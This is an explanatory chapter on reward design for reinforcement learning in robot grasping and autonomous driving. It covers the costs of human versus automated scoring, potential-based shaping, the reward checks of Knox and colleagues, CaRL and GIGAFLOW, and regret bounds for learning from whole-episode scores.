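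To check whether a grasp had succeeded, each robot dropped whatever it had picked up, and a program compared camera images to find what had changed, a method called background subtraction. If an object appeared in the bin after the drop, the gripper must have been holding it. The robots made more than 580,000 attempts over several weeks, and the final policy succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it had not seen before.

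Even a good check can mislabel many of the successes when success is rare. Early in the project, a hand-written program chose the grasps and succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. Suppose it succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts, and the check is wrong 2% of the time in both directions. It correctly marks 196 successes but also marks 16 of the 800 failures as successes, so about one recorded success in thirteen is false. (The 2% is an assumption, not a figure from *QT-Opt*.)

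### Scoring recorded streets by rule

Driving groups can avoid live measurement by scoring trajectories on logs that someone has already annotated. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ZTRS* because exploring on real roads is unsafe and realistic sensor simulation is expensive. They obtained 16,384 four-second trajectories by clustering recorded driving, and used rules to score each one in each of about 103,000 *NAVSIM* scenes. Human raters would need about 2.35 million hours to produce those roughly 1.7 billion scores at five seconds each.

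With so many scores, the policy doesn't have to learn by trying one action at a time. It assigns each trajectory a a probability π(a | s) in scene s, and training changes these probabilities in the direction

Σ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s), summed over all 16,384 trajectories

where Ψ is the trajectory's score after a penalty for inconsistency with the previous plan and a rescaling. Trajectories with above-average scores become more likely. When Li and colleagues instead updated the policy from one sampled trajectory at a time, its benchmark score fell from 85.3 to 75.0. They also left out the forgiveness rule during training, so a human violation did not erase the differences between candidates.

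The scores are cheap only because others had already paid for the annotation. *NAVSIM* uses 120 hours of driving, annotated with maps and object boxes, from what it describes as the largest annotated public driving dataset. A company that wants to train on its own streets has to produce equivalent annotations. Each scene is a single four-second decision, so the policy never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes during training.

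In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the policy keep driving in 3D reconstructions of recorded streets. They started with 2,000 hours of expert driving, which an automated pipeline annotated with maps and road users. From this they chose 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision, using 3,968 for training and the rest for testing. Each clip required its own reconstruction, made by 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits many small translucent blobs to the camera images so that a program can render the street from positions the original car never occupied.

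The reward has four terms, all of them penalties:

| Penalty for | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Hitting a moving road user | The car's box and the annotated boxes |
| Hitting a fixed object | The car's box and the reconstructed blobs |
| Straying from the path | The car's position and the human driver's recorded path |
| Pointing the wrong way | The car's heading and the human driver's heading |

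The last two terms need no map, but they penalize a safe alternative route if it differs enough from what the human did. A fault in the reconstruction, such as a blob hanging over the road, could also register as a collision. Any penalty ends the episode, because the rendered images usually become unreliable afterwards. Gao and colleagues report collisions in about 9% of test clips, against 27% for the best of three methods that only imitated human drivers. They also acknowledge that the rendering is weak for pedestrians, low light and viewpoints the original cameras didn't cover.

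### Other road users who cannot react

In both *ZTRS* and *RAD*, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. If the car edges into a gap, the driver behind keeps going, and the rules may record a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided by slowing down. If the car hangs back, the recorded traffic still brakes for the original car's position. The log contains only one future for each scene, so more annotation cannot show how other road users would have responded if the car had moved differently.

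This matters more for merging and negotiating at junctions, which depend on how others react, than for keeping to a lane on an empty road. *NAVSIM* also excuses certain rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hits the car, since the replayed vehicle could not have braked. That avoids unfair blame, but it means a policy gains little by accounting for traffic behind it. *S2Planner* (2026) therefore treats the score as a measure of one planned trajectory against a fixed future, not of long-term driving among people who respond.

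Some evidence suggests that the error is tolerable when the aim is to rank planners. *NAVSIM* compared its scores with results from a fuller simulator, where planners revised their plans while driving for 15 seconds. The scores agreed with those results better than an older measure did, which was based on distance from the human's path. Replacing the fuller simulator's replayed traffic with vehicles that react had little effect on the agreement. However, those vehicles followed lane centres according to a simple model, so the test provides little evidence about cases such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb.

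### Resets, safety drivers and repairs

On real hardware, running an episode costs money, as does scoring it. A safety driver paid $20 an hour costs $3.33 for our ten-minute drive, almost the same as a rater who watches the recording and gives one score. If the car takes another ten minutes to return to the start, the driver costs $6.67. Fuel, insurance and wear add to this cost.

Robots have similar costs. Ibarz and colleagues report that in most robot learning experiments up to then, one person closely watched one robot, reset the scene between attempts and stopped the robot when it did something unsafe. Engineers can reduce this labour by choosing a task that resets itself. In one set-up they describe, the robot works over a bin with tilted edges, so objects stay within reach and nobody has to put them back. This makes the task narrower, since a robot trained over a bin gets no practice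 with objects that roll off a table.

Running day and night also wears out the robot and everything it touches. Ibarz and colleagues recommend finding the cause of every human intervention, to make failures less frequent, and training on the data early to check that it is usable. A loose sensor that goes unnoticed for a weekend can spoil every score collected during it.

Another way to reduce the cost is to use fewer real episodes. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping policy that reached 70% success after training only in simulation, and 91% after further training on 5,000 real grasps. An earlier system needed more than 500,000 real grasps for the same result.

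### When equipment pays for itself

Instrumentation has a high fixed cost and a low cost per episode, while human scoring is the other way round. Let E be the fixed cost of the equipment, including the engineers' time, and m its running cost per episode. If h is the cost of human scoring per episode, from the formula in the previous section, the equipment breaks even after

N = E / (h − m)

episodes. The safety driver, the resets and the repairs drop out of this comparison if they are the same either way.

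Suppose a company already has a car with suitable sensors and spends 40,000 dollars on a map of the route, a tracker and scoring software. That would pay for 400 hours of engineering at 100 dollars an hour. Computing, map updates and spot checks add one dollar per drive. These figures are illustrative, and the costs of human rating are those worked out earlier for one rater at 20 dollars an hour.

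| Human scoring that the equipment replaces | Human cost per drive | Drives to break even | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole drive | $3.36 | about 16,900 | about 2,800 |
| One score per 30-second segment | $3.89 | about 13,800 | about 2,300 |
| One score per step | $170.00 | about 240 | about 40 |

A designer who needs a number at every step should therefore buy the equipment almost at once, provided it can measure the right things. A designer who can learn from one score per drive may never drive enough to recover the cost. If the safety driver gives that score on arrival, scoring takes five seconds and costs about three cents, which is less than the equipment's running cost, so the equipment never breaks even.

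The fixed cost may also recur. If roadworks or a new route makes the map useless after 5,000 drives, the company has to spend much of the 40,000 dollars again, long before it has saved that much on scoring individual drives.

The check for the grasping robots breaks even sooner because it is simple. Suppose an engineer takes a week to build it, at a cost of 3,000 dollars, and it costs almost nothing to run. If a person needs five seconds to judge the final image, each verdict costs about 2.8 cents, and the check pays for itself after 108,000 grasps. *QT-Opt* collected more than five times that number, and human verdicts on them would have cost about 16,000 dollars.

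Removing constant supervision can save more than that. With one operator for each of seven robots, 500 hours of operation cost 70,000 dollars in wages. If automatic scoring and self-resetting bins let one person look after all seven, the wages fall to 10,000 dollars. This saving requires both features, because a robot that scores its own attempts still needs an operator if someone has to pick objects up off the floor.

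## Writing a driving reward by hand

A program can use sensors and maps to measure how far a car has travelled and detect whether it has hit anything, but somebody has to decide how much each should count in the reward. Knox and colleagues find it easier to analyse the consequences of scoring a whole drive than of rewarding each step. If the score ranks two drives in the wrong order, a learning algorithm that works perfectly will choose the worse one.

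A designer can therefore start by listing the outcomes that matter and the people they matter to, then find a measurement for each outcome and combine the measurements into one score for a drive. The designer should define this score before deciding whether to add rewards that make learning easier.

### From outcomes to a score

Knox and colleagues list eight outcomes for driving: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Stakeholders include passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents. A passenger late for a flight and a family living on a quiet street want different speeds. A manufacturer serving different regions may need several rewards, or one that takes the context as an input.

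Even progress is hard to measure. An obvious measure is the distance gained along the route at each step, divided by the length of the whole route, which adds up to 1 over a successful drive. On average, a car that always stops exactly halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second as their taxi, because a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never set out. The harm depends on the purpose of the trip, and is greater for someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine than for someone going there for a snack.

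Breaking the law can lead to fines, time lost in court and possibly time in prison, which are not all measured in the same unit. The passengers' experience is even harder to measure. A car that brakes later than a person would can frighten its passengers even if it was never in danger. Surveys could record this, but whether passengers use the service again might be better evidence.

Designers usually combine the measurements in a weighted sum. A sum lets plenty of one thing make up for a shortage of another, which doesn't suit a goal such as "arrive and hit nobody", where both halves have to hold. The weights also need a justification. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms already share a unit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a ride is worth 10 dollars more than it costs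 to provide, one death outweighs 1.16 million rides. (A designer can also infer weights from how people drive, as a later section explains.)

Most of these terms are easy to divide into step rewards. Each step's reward rises with the progress made during that step and falls with the fuel used, and a collision penalty applies to the step where the collision happens.

### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

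A reward that measures only outcomes may give an untrained agent little to learn from. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers and lists sparse rewards among the persistent challenges. Designers respond with reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as staying in the middle of the lane. The agent may then pursue the added rewards at the expense of the outcomes.

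Suppose a car starts 400 metres from its destination and moves 100 metres at each step. After two steps it reaches a junction 200 metres from the destination. It can drive on and arrive two steps later, or turn and go round the block, which takes it back to the start in two steps. The car receives a reward of 10 when it arrives, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

To encourage progress, a designer adds 1 to the reward for every step that brings the car closer to the destination and nothing for a step that takes it further away. Each lap of the block now earns 2, because two of its steps bring the car closer, and the car can increase its reward indefinitely by driving more laps.

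Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that says how promising each state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be minus the distance to the destination in hundreds of metres, so it is −4 at the start and 0 on arrival. The first step earns 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03, and the second earns 1.02. Turning away from the destination costs 0.97, and returning to the start costs another 0.96. The car has to pay back nearly everything it gained on the way to the junction. These are the discounted totals:

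| Behaviour | Arrival reward | Added by naive progress reward | Added by potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the destination | 9.70 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Circle the block for ever | 0 | 50.50 | 4.00 |

With the naive reward, circling is worth 50.50 and arriving only 13.64, whereas with the potential-based reward, circling is worth 4.00 and arriving 13.70. F adds the same total to both because, after discounting, the positive part of F at each step cancels the negative part at the next. This leaves only the starting potential, which the car cannot change.

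Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses. Knox and colleagues call this guarantee policy invariance. The choice of potential still affects learning speed, since a good one speeds up learning and a poor one may slow it down.

The guarantee requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, including at a crash. If the car crashes on the step after the junction, that step's F is 0 − (−2) = 2, which looks like a bonus for crashing. This term brings the drive's shaping total to 4, the same as for the others, so a designer who deletes it as an apparent mistake changes the relative value of the drives. The guarantee also preserves any faults in the original reward. If a reckless policy was best before shaping, it will still be best afterwards.

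### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions that a designer can apply without training anything, or just by looking at trained policies. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them.

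The first check is for unsafe shaping, which means rewarding a way of driving without a guarantee or good argument that the reward is harmless. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping, and two more arguably did. One reward penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Another penalised having the turn signal on. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed policy invariance.

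The second check is whether the reward ranks two drives the way nearly everyone would. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. One of the seven came with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre gained, and its penalty for total collision damage was 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scored about 501 points and staying parked scored 0.

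The third check extends this comparison to uncertain outcomes by calculating the crash rate above which staying parked has a higher expected reward than driving.

The fourth check is for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect progress rewards. These show up as bad habits in a trained policy. To test a suspected loophole, the designer takes a recorded drive that contains the habit, edits it as little as possible to remove the habit, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably rewards the habit.

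The fifth check is for missing outcomes. A reward that includes progress but omits the passengers' experience does not penalise violent acceleration. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten rewards lacked at least one of the eight outcomes in their list, though they call this judgement highly subjective.

The first warning is against counting the same harm twice. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts a dented bumper twice. The designer can't just drop one penalty, because collisions also hurt people and repair costs also include ordinary wear. Instead, the designer has to remove the overlap from one of them.

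The next warning concerns rewards that designers have tuned by trial and error, a practice common enough to need its own discussion.

The last warning sign is an incomplete description. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, its discount, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. These details can change what the reward means. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a slow car loses one point a second if it makes ten decisions a second, but half a point if it makes five.

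### How many crashes a reward accepts

Suppose a successful drive has a return of +10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a drive that ends in a crash halfway has a return of −40. The route is 2 km long. The order is right, so this reward passes the second check. Let p be the share of drives that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

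10p − 40(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.8. At that point the car completes four drives for every crash. It covers 2 km on each successful drive and 1 km on the one that fails, so

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length = (4 + 0.5) × 2 = 9 km

An agent maximising this reward would therefore drive rather than stay parked, even if it crashed every 10 km. Few people would accept that crash rate, so the penalty of 40 is too small, even though it is larger than the reward of 10.

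The designer can also choose the distance per crash first and calculate the crash return from it. To require 1,000,000 km per crash, there have to be 499,999.5 successful drives per crash. Each successful drive has a return of 10, so a crash needs a return of −4,999,995. The distance per crash also depends on the length of the route. With the original returns of +10 and −40, a 20 km route would give 90 km per crash instead of 9.

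Only two of the nine testable rewards in the review passed the second check, and neither did well on this one. In the stricter of the two, from a system called LeTS-Drive, the return was about −516 for a crash halfway, −120 for running out of time while parked and −31 for success, which is negative because every step carries a small penalty. Driving and parking had the same expected return at p = 0.96, which on the system's 40-metre routes means one crash per 1.02 km. For the other reward, the break-even rate was one crash per 110 metres.

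For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans of different ages drive per police-reported collision. They took the figure for 16- and 17-year-olds, the worst group, and divided it by 37 to allow for the extra risk from drinking. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this estimate for drunk teenagers. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they do would be acceptable.

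The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, but it would have to be enormously wrong for any of the rewards to pass the test. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold to the standards of a real road. The test also doesn't measure how often the trained policies crashed. Even if the crash penalty is tiny, a policy may avoid crashes because they stop it from earning more progress rewards.

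### Why the penalty stays small

A large crash penalty can keep a policy from learning to drive, which gives designers a practical reason to choose a small one. Suppose a policy early in training crashes on half its drives. If a crash has a return of −5 million, driving has an expected return of about −2.5 million, while staying parked has a return of 0. Staying parked is better for a policy that drives this badly, so the algorithm may settle on never moving. It then collects no more driving experience and cannot improve.

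Knox and colleagues reply that this argument confuses the goal with the current state of the learner. The penalty needed to discourage crashes without making the car park depends on how well the car currently drives. It would have to change as the car improves, so it cannot also describe what the designer wants. In the 2 km example, a policy that crashes on one drive in ten scores higher by driving than by parking only if the crash return is above −90. The limit is −990 for a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred, and −9,990 for one that crashes on one in a thousand.

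Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the true penalty and still get the car moving. One is to start reinforcement learning from a good policy, so that driving is already worth the risk. The other is temporary shaping, in which the designer fixes the true penalty, begins training with a much smaller one, and raises it towards the true value as the crash rate falls. Once the shaping has ended, the policy is optimising the true reward, so policy invariance holds. They did not test either remedy, and they list a practical demonstration as future work.

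A very large penalty also makes the return noisy. At one crash per million kilometres, one 2 km drive in 500,000 ends in a crash. If a crash returns −5 million and a success returns 10, the standard deviation of a single drive's return is about 7,000. Reducing the standard deviation of the average return to 10 would take about 500,000 drives, which is feasible in a simulator but not with one test car.

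### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Knox and colleagues asked how the rewards were designed, and all eight groups that described their process had used some form of trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

This process tends to catch the worst loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic ones in the publications. But the designer fits the reward to one algorithm, one set of test conditions and one length of training. Trials are usually short, and the final run may be much longer, giving the agent time to find faults that no trial exposed. A tuned reward also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a laboratory tunes its reward with algorithm A and reports that A beats B, part of the difference may come from the tuning.

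They consider two kinds of tuning legitimate. A designer may adjust a separate shaping reward, because it is part of the method for solving the problem. A designer may also change the true reward after learning something about the task, for example by seeing a trained car brake in a way that frightens passengers. That change should reflect only what the designer learned.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so that the best reward for one is not the best for another. They then found evidence of the same overfitting in a controlled study of experts designing rewards.

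The experts also tended to judge each state-action pair by itself, although the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. For example, 1 point for every step in the middle of the lane and 100 points for arrival both seem reasonable on their own. On our ten-minute drive, the lane reward can total 6,000 points. A car that takes twenty minutes can collect 12,000, so driving slowly scores higher than arriving on time.

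### Route completion as the only source of reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the usual sum with a much simpler reward. At each step the car receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that it completed during the step. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. A speeding car therefore earns less for the same distance. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive, and the car loses the rest of the route. T is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or a red light, and 0 otherwise.

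CaRL mainly compares its reward with the one from Roach, an earlier CARLA system. Roach's reward adds up terms for the right speed, position and heading, as defined by hand-written rules. One term rewards the car for standing still at a red light. CARLA's lights are red for long periods and green for short ones, so some policies learned to ignore the green light and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policies eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached a green light. CaRL's reward removes this incentive because a route contains only 100 points, and a stationary car earns none of them.

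The simpler reward was better only under some conditions. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of samples used for each update. The scores below are averages over five training runs. They range from 0 to 100 and combine route completion with penalties for infractions.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
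|---|---|---|
| Roach, with many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion only | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the Roach reward produced cars that didn't drive at all on many routes, because they could collect the position and heading rewards while parked. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth the updates, so the learner more easily gets stuck in such a local optimum. A designer tuning by trial and error would have picked the Roach reward at a batch size of 256 and CaRL's at 1,024.

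Large batches make it practical to train on many machines. Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million samples to 300 million, and the score rose from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22 with its published settings, and a planner that learned by imitation scored 62. A rule-based planner scored highest, at 73, helped by advance information about which difficult situations it would meet. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving, their method scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with traffic that reacts. It beat the other purely learned planners there but scored slightly below a rule-based one.

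In these experiments, the planner received the true positions of everything around it. Jaeger and colleagues have not tested the planner on a real car, and they warn that its driving may be uncomfortable because they set wide limits for the comfort rule.

### Self-play with randomised weights

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, relied on large-scale simulation. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on its streets, all controlled by copies of the same policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. One training run covers 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It costs less than 8,000 dollars, at their estimate of under 5 dollars per million kilometres. The million kilometres needed to average out a very large crash penalty would take about eight minutes.

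A road user earns points for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. It loses points for running red lights and stop signs, and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. Unusually, the simulator draws different weights for each road user and gives them to the policy as input, a technique called reward conditioning. An agent with a small penalty for running red lights, for example, may run them to save time. The policy learns the whole range of driving styles, and an operator can choose one afterwards by setting the weights, without further training.

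The policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because simulated traffic swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision under way.

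In a longer test inside GIGAFLOW, vehicles averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash and a San Francisco study that found one crash per 24,800 km. Conditions in the simulator were much easier, because the test reduced the random disturbances in the vehicles' motion and every road user ran the same policy with weights that put safety first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about the physical world until such a policy has been transferred to it.

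### Whether the newer rewards pass

CaRL does well on the checks for shaping and loopholes. It pays for an outcome, leaves the method to the car, and offers a finite amount of reward. But it fails the comparison between crashing and staying parked. A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. In fact, crashing beats parking as soon as the car has completed 1% of the route, or about 15 metres of a 1.5 km route. To demand a million kilometres per crash on such a route, T would have to be about 67 million. (The nuPlan version also pays a small bonus for every frame the car survives. A parked car collects that too, so the comparison there depends on the size of the bonus.)

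Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small because, early in training, a larger one would penalise the car for starting to drive. The best possible policy under their reward still avoids collisions, since a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the route. The trained car also hit other vehicles at about a seventh of Roach's rate. The small penalty matters when the car has to choose between taking a risk and waiting. If an obstacle blocks the road halfway, waiting earns nothing more, while getting past leads to the other 50 points. If q is the chance of a crash, trying to pass is worth 50(1 − q) − q, which is positive for any q below 98%. CaRL's benchmark has only 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, which is too little driving to show whether a trained car is safe enough for real roads.

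CaRL's reward also has no term for travel time, because the discount already favours earlier rewards. In Knox and colleagues' terms, this puts part of the goal into a setting of the algorithm, so changing the discount later would also change how much the car hurries.

GIGAFLOW's reward includes terms for staying centred and aligned, which Knox and colleagues would class as shaping, but no term for fuel or wear. The results of the crash and indifference checks depend on the reward's weights, which vary from one agent to the next. Whoever deploys the policy would have to choose a set of weights and run the calculation with those. Randomising the weights therefore only postpones the decision about risk. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) makes the related point that reward conditioning shifts the design effort from shaping the reward to choosing the distribution of its weights.

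*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also compared a simple reward, covering goals, collisions and leaving the road, with a complex one that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. It tested the trained policies in traffic made up of copies of themselves and in rule-based traffic. The gap in performance between the two kinds of traffic was larger with the complex reward. A designer who adds terms to improve behaviour should therefore test the policy among drivers it did not train with.

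Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to follow GIGAFLOW's recipe and ran into two of the flaws on Knox and colleagues' list. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained policies by self-play on a detailed map of a real city where they hope to deploy them, whereas GIGAFLOW had trained only on synthetic maps (*TerraZero*, 2026). Their policies did worse than GIGAFLOW's on CARLA and Waymax. They traced the shortfall to failures including a loophole at traffic lights and a reward that gave the car no incentive to stop at stop signs. Reward conditioning did produce the variety of driving styles they intended.

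Self-play rewards may also give no credit for driving that people can predict. According to *SPACeR* (2025), a policy that maximises its reward among copies of itself can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. *SPACeR* adds a reward for resembling human driving, derived from a model trained on recordings.

An operator of a reward-conditioned policy could try to pass the indifference check by raising the collision weight at run time until the reward requires a million kilometres per crash. But the policy was trained only on weights from the range its designers sampled. If that range stops at a penalty of 100, a penalty of 5 million is unlike any input in training, and the policy may not drive any more carefully. The designers would have to include such penalties in training, which brings back the problem of a beginner policy that learns to stay parked.

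## Learning from one score per episode

Having a safety driver score a drive on arrival adds about three cents to the cost of the drive. That single score covers 6,000 steps, so the learning algorithm has to estimate how much each step contributed to it.

### One equation per drive

Take a much shorter drive of ten steps, and suppose that each step is either smooth or a harsh brake. Let x be the worth of a smooth step and y the worth of a harsh brake. On the first drive the car makes eight smooth steps and two harsh brakes, and the passenger gives it a score of 2. On the second it makes nine smooth steps and one harsh brake, and the score is 6. Each drive gives one linear equation:

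8x + 2y = 2

9x + y = 6

The second equation gives y = 6 − 9x. Substituting this into the first gives 12 − 10x = 2, so x = 1 and y = −3. We can therefore work out the penalty for a harsh brake from the two totals, even though the passenger didn't score individual steps.

Real scores contain noise, so a long list of such equations will rarely have an exact solution. Efroni and colleagues therefore use regularised least squares. Let d be the list of visit counts for one drive, with an entry for every state-action pair, and let G be the drive's score. The estimate r̂ is the list of step rewards that minimises

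Σ (d · r − G)² + λ‖r‖², summed over all drives so far

The first term penalises rewards that fail to add up to the observed scores. The second, weighted by a small positive number λ, penalises large rewards and guarantees a unique answer. If D is the table with one row of counts per drive, the solution is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀG

where G now stands for the whole list of scores and I is the identity matrix. With only the two drives above and λ = 1, the penalty has a large effect, and the formula returns 0.68 for a smooth step and −1.16 for a harsh brake. After a hundred drives of each kind it returns 0.99 and −2.95.

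### Drives that are too much alike

Suppose the first drive has eight smooth steps and two harsh brakes, as before, but the second has four smooth steps and one harsh brake. Their scores are 2 and 1. The second equation is half of the first, so it adds no information. Rewards of 1 for a smooth step and −3 for a harsh brake fit both drives, but so do rewards of 0 and 1. With a very small λ, least squares gives the smallest rewards that fit, about 0.24 and 0.06, which makes a harsh brake look mildly good. More drives with the same four-to-one mix would not change this.

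Drives that differ only slightly are nearly as bad, because they magnify the effect of scoring errors on the estimates. If the passenger in the original example gives the first drive a 3 instead of a 2, the estimated worth of a harsh brake moves from −3 to −2.1. If one drive had instead contained ten smooth steps and the other five smooth steps and five harsh brakes, an error of 1 in either score would have moved that estimate by at most 0.2.

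Determining every step reward also takes at least as many episodes as there are unknown rewards. A car with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 step rewards, so it needs at least 5,000 drives with linearly independent visit counts.

### Choosing informative drives

A learner therefore has to choose drives that score well and that it can learn from. Efroni and colleagues give two ways to do this when the learner already knows the dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

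The optimistic algorithm works out the expected visit counts d of each policy and picks the policy with the highest value of

d · r̂ + ℓ √(dᵀA⁻¹d), where A = DᵀD + λI

The first part is the policy's estimated return, and the second is an uncertainty bonus weighted by ℓ. After the two uninformative drives above, with λ = 1, the square root is 0.89 for another drive with eight smooth steps and two harsh brakes, 2.64 for ten smooth steps, and 3.70 for five of each. If ℓ is large enough, the algorithm tries the drive with five harsh brakes and learns straight away that harsh braking is bad. That test would be unsafe on a public road, so a designer would have to exclude unsafe policies before the algorithm chooses.

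The bonus also makes choosing a policy computationally very hard in general. Efroni and colleagues offer Thompson sampling as an alternative. It adds random noise to the estimated rewards, and ordinary planning methods can then find the best policy for the altered rewards. The noise is larger where past drives provide little information, so the learner still tries unfamiliar behaviour.

If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can estimate them from the log by counting how often each action led to each state. Efroni and colleagues' third algorithm does this, keeps the random noise, and adds a bonus of roughly H/√n to any state-action pair that the car has visited n times. The least-squares step uses the actual visit counts, so errors in the estimated dynamics do not distort the reward estimate.

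### What the regret bounds promise

Theorists judge such algorithms by their regret, the total return lost during learning compared with the best policy. In the bounds below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. If regret grows as √K, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so halving that loss takes four times as many episodes.

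Later work has improved on the first bounds. When the dynamics are known, Du and colleagues remove a factor of √H by starting with exploratory episodes chosen to cover all the unknown rewards. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a nearly optimal bound for large K, using tighter limits on the rewards and a reference model of the dynamics to guide exploration.

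As a practical example of the bounds, suppose a car drives for ten seconds on an empty road. It has ten possible speeds and ten positions across the lane, so S = 100, and it has A = 5 actions and H = 100 steps. No policy can lose more than 100 per episode, so a bound is uninformative until it falls below 100.

| Algorithm | Dynamics | Regret bound | Episodes before the bound says anything |
|---|---|---|---|
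| Efroni and colleagues, optimistic | Known | SAH√K | 250,000 |
| Efroni and colleagues, Thompson sampling | Known | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | 125 million |
| Efroni and colleagues, Thompson sampling with bonus | Learned | S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K | 1.25 trillion |
| Du and colleagues | Known | SA√(HK) | 2,500 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learned | √(SAH³K) | 50,000 |

The last column is a rough guide because it ignores constants, logarithms and terms that matter only early in training. The bounds cover the worst case, so an algorithm may learn much faster on a particular task. They are also large partly because the proofs are not yet tight. Lancewicki and Mansour's *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) improved the best earlier bound for one setting by a factor of H²S⁵A², which is 2.5 quadrillion in this example.

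That paper concerns adversarial losses, where the loss at each step may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. A rater whose standards drift would be a mild case. With known dynamics, the best possible regret is of order H²√(SAK) when the learner sees only episode totals. Lancewicki and Mansour give H√(SAK) for a learner that sees each step's loss. In the worst case, then, having only totals multiplies the regret by H. Reaching the same average loss per episode would take H² times as many episodes, or 10,000 times as many for our ten seconds of driving.

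*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that work whether or not the scores drift, which a designer may not know in advance. With known dynamics, the algorithms' regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes if the scoring is stable, and with the square root of that number if it drifts.

### Few states, additive scores, visible trajectories

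Most of these results treat states as unrelated, so nothing learned at 49 km/h carries over to 50. Including the gap to the car ahead, with ten possible values, multiplies the number of states by ten. Cassel and colleagues' *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) avoids this by describing each state-action pair with d numerical features. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the learner estimates only d weights. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of d√(HK) for this model when the dynamics are known, and show that no algorithm can do much better.

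Many hand-written driving rewards are weighted sums of measurements such as jerk and distance from the lane centre. A designer who can measure these but cannot decide on the weights could fit them to passengers' scores for whole trips. However, the guarantees for linear models also require the probabilities of moving between states to be linear in the same features.

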